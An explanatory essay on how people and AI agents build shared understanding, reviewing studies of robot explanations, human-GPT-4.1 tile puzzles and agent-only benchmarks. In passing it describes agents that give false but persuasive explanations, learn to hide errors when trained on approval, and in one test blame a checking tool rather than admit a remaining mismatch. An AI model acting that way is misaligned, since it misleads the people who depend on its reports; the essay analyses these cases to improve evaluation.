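An agent can also use a false explanation to persuade a person to accept its plan. The rescue robot could tell the commander that a locked door cuts off both the corridor and the stairwell. This would justify the basement route with one change to the map instead of two. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) points out that model reconciliation normally rules out such lies by requiring every change to match the robot's model. If designers dropped that requirement, a search for the shortest explanation would sometimes return the lie.

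A true explanation can leave out what matters most. The robot's minimal explanation doesn't mention the missing floor in the loading bay, because the commander can accept the basement route without knowing about it. But a rescue crew that finds the gap in the wall needs to know that the floor is missing.

A study can show whether an agent informs people or merely persuades them only if it includes cases where the agent is wrong. Suppose participants judge a robot's plans, half of which are good. The figures below are invented.

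| Explanation | Accept good plans | Accept bad plans | Overall agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Persuasive | 95% | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Informative | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Of the two explanations, only the informative one improves decisions. The improvement is large, even though agreement doesn't increase. The persuasive explanation greatly increases agreement, and it would score slightly higher in a study that tested only good plans.

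The 2018 experiment with the rescue maps comes close to that design. Participants were told they would lose 400 points for accepting a plan that couldn't work, but all the plans could work. Most said the explanations were helpful and their trust in the robot had grown. The robot's explanations were true, so they had reason to trust it, but the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed a mistake.

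Researchers can also test people's beliefs directly. They could ask the commander to mark every blocked route on a blank map, including some the robot never mentioned, or to plan a route to a different room. The chess study similarly used new puzzles, so its results are better evidence of learning than the grandmasters' praise for AlphaZero's ideas.

The difference matters even more if developers train agents on people's reactions. An agent rewarded whenever someone accepts its explanation would learn to give persuasive explanations, just as agents trained on evaluators' approval can learn to hide their errors. Rewarding the agent when the person later makes good decisions would be safer, but only if the person sometimes has good reason to reject what the agent proposes.

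## Can people and agents build common ground by working together?

An agent that explains its plan mostly passes information one way, whereas people who work together constantly correct each other's understanding, often with a single word or a nod. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process *grounding*. Through it, people add what someone has said to their common ground, which is the knowledge and assumptions they know they share.

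### How people ground what they say

A contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents something, and the other shows they have understood it. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She isn't sure she caught the end of the question, so she says "have a car?" He confirms, and she answers no. Alan said the whole question in his first turn, but he succeeded in asking it only once Barbara had checked what he said and begun to answer.

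Barbara's check also shows Alan what to repair. If she didn't notice that he spoke, he would have to get her attention. If she noticed but didn't catch the words, he would have to repeat them, and if she caught the words but didn't understand them, he would have to rephrase.

People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as an "uh huh", a fitting reply or continued attention, rather than treating silence as proof. A fitting reply shows understanding and moves the conversation on at the same time, which avoids an endless exchange where every "uh huh" needs its own acknowledgement.

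People work at understanding each other only until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. Clark and Brennan call this the *grounding criterion*. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of two people who arrange to meet at a restaurant. If one of them will be at the bar anyway and doesn't mind when the other arrives, he needs less evidence that the other has understood the time.

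Grounding also explains why people's references grow shorter as they work together. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated two students on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 abstract figures. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order and had to get the other student to match it. One director called a figure "the person ice skating that has two arms", in a questioning tone, to check whether the description was enough. The partner could accept it, ask about it or offer a better one.

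Over repeated rounds, the descriptions became shorter and needed fewer turns. Once both students have accepted a description, their shared history helps them identify the figure, so "the ice skater" may be enough. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that people try to minimise their combined effort. Offering a rough description and letting the listener help often takes less total effort than composing a perfect one. Brennan and Clark found in 1996 that pairs may keep an agreed name even after a more efficient one becomes available.

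### A puzzle for a person and a language model

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether the same thing happens between a person and an AI model. The researchers, from Microsoft and Harvard, paired each of 40 people with GPT-4.1 over text chat. The Helper could see a target pattern of four tiles. The Worker had 24 tiles, many of them similar, and had to build the pattern without seeing it. After a practice puzzle, each pair did four puzzles that used the same few tiles in new arrangements, so a tile name the pair agreed on in the first puzzle would have been useful in the rest.

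Half of the people were Helpers and half were Workers. In half of the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's board whenever the Worker sent a message. Each of the four combinations of role (Helper or Worker) and setup (with or without pictures) had ten people.

Pairs with this shared view more often reproduced the pattern exactly than pairs without it did (χ²(1) = 11.57, p < 0.001). In most other respects, they differed from the human pairs in earlier research.

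| | Expected from research on human pairs | People with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a shared view | Higher | Higher |
| Success over repeated puzzles | Rises | No significant change |
| Words used without a shared view | More | About the same |
| Clarifications and repairs without a shared view | More | Fewer |
| Names for the pieces | Pairs settle on shared ones | Few shared names, and fewer over time |

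The number of expressions that both partners used fell significantly over the puzzles when they had a shared view (F(1, 28) = 12.28, p < 0.001), but the fall was not significant when they didn't. This evidence is ambiguous because a pair that has agreed on names for a few tiles also needs fewer expressions. It is more telling that GPT-4.1 kept using long descriptions, such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", when its partner just wrote "the checkerboard".

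People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. When GPT-4.1 was the Worker, it moved tiles with commands that required each tile's ID number, and it mentioned these numbers in the chat. Some people began using them too, writing "ID0" instead of describing the tile. This saved typing, but they had to remember the numbers or ask for a list.

The chat logs help explain why pairs without a shared view did badly. After placing a tile, one person asked GPT-4.1, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see the board and gave the next instruction instead of asking the person to describe the board. In a pair with a shared view, the person told the model to rotate a cream tile by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same tile unrotated, and the person had to correct it again.

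With a shared view, human Workers asked fewer questions as the puzzles went on. People also do this when they come to understand each other, but Poelitz and colleagues suspect that these Workers asked less because the model did so little with their questions. Helpers also kept having to make repairs. They seem to have corrected the errors they could see without reaching an agreement that would have prevented later ones.

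The study had no human pairs using the same chat program, so some of the differences may come from typing instead of talking. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. Newer models have done similar tasks, though with other agents as partners.

### When each party holds different information

Researchers have built several other tasks that nobody can complete with their own information alone. In Zhu, Bradford and colleagues' *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026), only people do the task, and AI models try to follow what happens. Three directors each see a picture of one side of a Lego structure, without knowing which side it is. They guide a builder, who sees none of the pictures and is the only one allowed to touch the blocks. The group finishes when all three directors agree that the builder's structure matches their pictures, but it succeeds only if they are right. One of the ten groups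 worked for almost 54 minutes and still failed. The others took an average of seven minutes.

The researchers gave language models a record of each group's speech, gestures and actions, and asked how the blocks were arranged. They scored the answers by

2 × correct relations / (relations the model listed + relations in the structure)

If a structure has ten relations between blocks and a model lists eight, six of them correctly, it scores 12/18, or 0.67. The best model, Qwen3-4B, averaged about that for the finished structures in nine groups. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.47, and GPT-5-mini averaged 0.25, with GPT-5 filling in when GPT-5-mini left out answers. None scored above 0.14 for single turns. Two of these models are very small and all are now old, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

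The models also had to infer which beliefs the group shared. Their answers overlapped little with the conclusions drawn from logical rules based on the assumption that people believe what they see, do and say. But a structure built from those conclusions scored only 0.37 against the real one, so the rules were often wrong too.

In *PARLEY*, which involves only agents, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of GPT-4o agents four tasks, with up to 30 turns per task. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers added instructions on how to collaborate.

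| Task | What the agents had to do | Success | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | One describes a sequence, the other reproduces it | 34% | 46% |
| Map | One sees the map, the other moves | 55% | 68% |
| Grid | One can place only crosses, the other only circles | 73% | 80% |
| Scenes | Find the differences between their two pictures | 80% | 88% |

The agents succeeded in 60.5% of 400 conversations. All the conversations that ended within six turns succeeded, but only 19% of those still going at turn 20 did. Agents ignored or misused feedback in 78.5% of the failed conversations and 21.5% of the successful ones. In one grid task, a checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents declared that the grids matched and blamed the tool.

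Among other things, the added instructions told agents to treat their first interpretation as a hypothesis, to change strategy after two failures and to confirm that they understood each other. Overall success rose to 70.5% (p = 0.019), although the gain was not significant for any single task. Since the agents received all the instructions at once, the result doesn't show which ones helped.

Chen, Sun and colleagues' *CollabSim* (2026) also used only agents, but with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. After every action, the researchers asked each agent about the situation, its partners' aims and its own plan, then measured how similar the agents' answers were in meaning.

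| Task | Situation | Partners' aims | Own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing alone or in a group fund | 0.893 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Choosing a candidate from scattered facts | 0.912 | 0.856 | 0.889 |
| Making and trading shapes | 0.881 | 0.855 | 0.868 |
| Guiding someone along a route | 0.840 | 0.787 | 0.764 |

In every task, the agents agreed more about the situation than about their partners' intentions, and the gap was largest where agents had private information. The researchers conclude that a partner's intent is especially hard to align on. That is plausible, but this measure is a poor test of it because partners with different roles should give different answers about each other's intent. In the route task, a guide with a full map directs a follower, who draws the route on a map that shows only landmarks. If both understand each other perfectly, the guide will answer that its partner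 is trying to draw, and the follower will answer that its partner is trying to give directions. A better test would compare what the guide says about the follower's plan with what the follower says about its own plan.

Agreement can also lead a group to a bad result. In larger investment groups, the agents' answers became more similar because they all recognised that investing alone was safer. The group fund stayed small even though the agents understood each other well enough.

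The route task also tested a shared view, in which the guide could see the drawing. With this view, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98 and Claude's from 0.45 to 0.61, but Qwen3.6's fell from 0.52 to 0.23. These figures may come from very few sessions. Among agents given extra instructions about collaboration, Qwen improved and Claude stayed about the same.

A shared view didn't improve people's accuracy in a similar task. In Chen, Lu and colleagues' *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), 25 pairs of people drew a route together by text chat and recorded their thoughts at each step. Their accuracy was 0.65 with a shared view and 0.67 without one, but people with the shared view more often felt that their partner had understood them. This suggests that feeling understood is a poor guide to how well the work is going, though 25 pairs are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the shared view.

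The researchers then asked models to predict what each person would record next. GPT-5.5 correctly predicted how followers saw their partner's understanding in at least 70% of cases, but only 36% to 37% for guides. Even the 70% is less impressive given that people said their partner had understood them for about 65% of actions in the test sessions, so a model that always predicted this answer would have been right about 65% of the time across the two roles.

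### Why common ground decays in long projects

A puzzle takes minutes and has a fixed target. In a project that lasts months, people and agents also have to remember what they agreed and notice when it no longer applies. Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022), in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, observed that the agents of the time couldn't understand a remark like "do you recall when we had an issue like this yesterday", because they had no record of working with that person. Many teams have since given their agents shared files, which solve the memory problem but create another.

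Lindley and colleagues describe the new problem in terms of *coordination continuity*, the extent to which people and agents keep a workable basis for acting together as the work changes. What a file means for the work changes over time, even though the file remains. One of their cases is their own shared repository, the Assembly, which they used from March to October 2026. It held goals, specifications, instructions for agents and a transcript of every meeting.

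The team once used it to prepare for a meeting with an engineering group. They wrote a file stating their goal, to demonstrate their technology and explore a collaboration. One agent helped turn this goal into a specification with an outline and a timeline, and another used the specification to generate a presentation. At each step, someone had decided that the file was a good enough basis for the next one.

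People could then revise the presentation without updating the specification, which might leave the specification out of date. After the meeting, both files described a past event but stayed in the repository unchanged. If someone later asked an agent to prepare for a second meeting with the same group, the agent could easily mistake the old goal for the current one.

The information needed to avoid this mistake may exist outside the goal files. People often developed their intentions in meetings without updating those files. The Assembly contained 186 meeting transcripts, but agents consulted the goals and specifications first. People also developed their intentions in conversations with agents, and those conversations never entered the shared record.

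In Clark and Brennan's terms, the team accepted the goal for one purpose, which has now passed. Every new reader still sees the goal in the file, but nobody has accepted it again. Adding more files may therefore not help, and the context files that Gloaguen and others tested generally didn't help.

People can lose common ground in the same way without any agents. Lindley and colleagues also studied a machine-learning team whose members thought they shared an objective but understood its priorities differently, and often discovered this only at their next meeting. Agents made the problem worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could keep up with. These accounts come from small teams, so they show how common ground can weaken but not how often it does.

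### What the remedies ask of people

Every remedy takes effort from someone. *Grounding in Multi-modal Task-Oriented Collaboration* (Dillenbourg, Traum and Schneider, 1996) lists the ways grounding takes time and effort, including reading and interpreting messages, waiting for them and repairing mistakes. An agent can write a long message in seconds, but its user still has to read it.

Of these remedies, *shared views* require the least work from people. In the puzzle study, the system sent the picture of the board automatically, so a human Worker had nothing extra to do, and a human Helper only had to look at it and spot mistakes. The study also provides the best evidence that any of these remedies works for people with an AI partner. But a shared view shows only the current state of the work, so it would not reveal that an agent was working towards last month's goal until the agent had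 done something visibly wrong.

*Clarifying questions* can reveal such a mistake earlier, but people have to stop and answer them. Lindley and colleagues studied a scientific team that used "question loops", in which an agent asked structured questions one at a time before it wrote any code. The team often answered them together. Three members gave different answers to one question, and had not realised until then that they disagreed. The benefit was large, but answering took everyone's time, and the agent's record didn't always include the reasons for the team's final answer.

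An agent should therefore ask only when the answer would change what it does next. Suppose a question takes two minutes of someone's time and always settles the matter, while a wrong guess takes them 40 minutes to fix. Asking saves time on average if the agent has more than a 5% chance of guessing wrong. If the mistake took only four minutes to fix, the threshold would be 50%. This is an example of the grounding criterion, because the amount of checking depends on what is at stake. The agent needs a reasonable estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, but the agents in *PARLEY* often sounded confident when they had misread the screen.

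*Stated assumptions* interrupt people less. An agent might write, "I'm assuming the goal from March still applies," and carry on. The user has to read this and object if it is wrong. If they say nothing, the agent has only their silence as evidence, and people don't accept silence as evidence from each other. Lindley and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which people gave AI models infrequent and poor feedback, so silence may often mean that nobody read the message. Users are more likely to answer a list of two or three assumptions that would cause serious problems if wrong than a list of twenty.

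*Checks at consequential moments* take more effort but happen less often. Lindley and colleagues define these moments as points where an action depends on something that may be out of date, and where a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. Handing a task to someone else is one example. The reviewer has to work out what changed and why. In the scientific team, a single analysis by an agent could take several specialists to verify.

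None of these studies measured whether such checks prevent mistakes. The nearest evidence is a 2021 experiment, also cited by Lindley and colleagues, which tested designs that made people think for themselves before accepting an AI system's advice. People relied less on bad advice, but the designs were more of a burden to use. Long projects could sensibly combine a shared view throughout with a few demanding checks before actions that are hard to reverse. The agent could then ask questions only when it can't find the answer in the record.

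### Does "got it" mean anything?

An agent can write "got it" or repeat someone's words just because people do so in the text it learned from. Poelitz and colleagues raise this objection, and their results support it. Messages of acceptance dominated the conversations of pairs without a shared view, and these pairs made the most mistakes.

Telling agents to build common ground may only make them use more of the phrases associated with it. *CollabSim* gave some agents instructions based on theories of common ground. In the task with scattered facts, three agents had to choose a candidate. The facts they all had favoured the wrong one, so they needed to ask each other for the rest. Some of the instructed agents treated the theory as a guide to politeness and agreed early. When messages were limited to 15 words, GPT-5.5 agents chose correctly without the instructions and wrongly with them. They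 chose correctly either way when messages could be longer.

People can also say they understand when they don't. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that a listener who lets the conversation continue may wrongly believe they understood, or may be pretending. But a person who says "got it" usually behaves differently afterwards, and researchers can check whether an agent does too.

The cream tile is a simple test because an agent that has made the correction part of the common ground should rotate the tile in the next puzzle without another reminder. If there are two striped tiles, the agent should ask which one its partner means by "the striped one", unless the pair has already used that name for one of them. If its partner's instruction contradicts something they agreed earlier, the agent should point this out before acting.

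Researchers could also replace the agent halfway through with a copy that hasn't seen the conversation. If the person's short names depend on common ground, the copy should do worse than the original. If it does just as well, the names were clear enough on their own, and the pair's success is no evidence that they had built common ground. Replacing the person would test whether the person's side of the work depends on common ground too. A newcomer who reads "put ID0 on 0,0" won't know which tile to look for, although the agent will.
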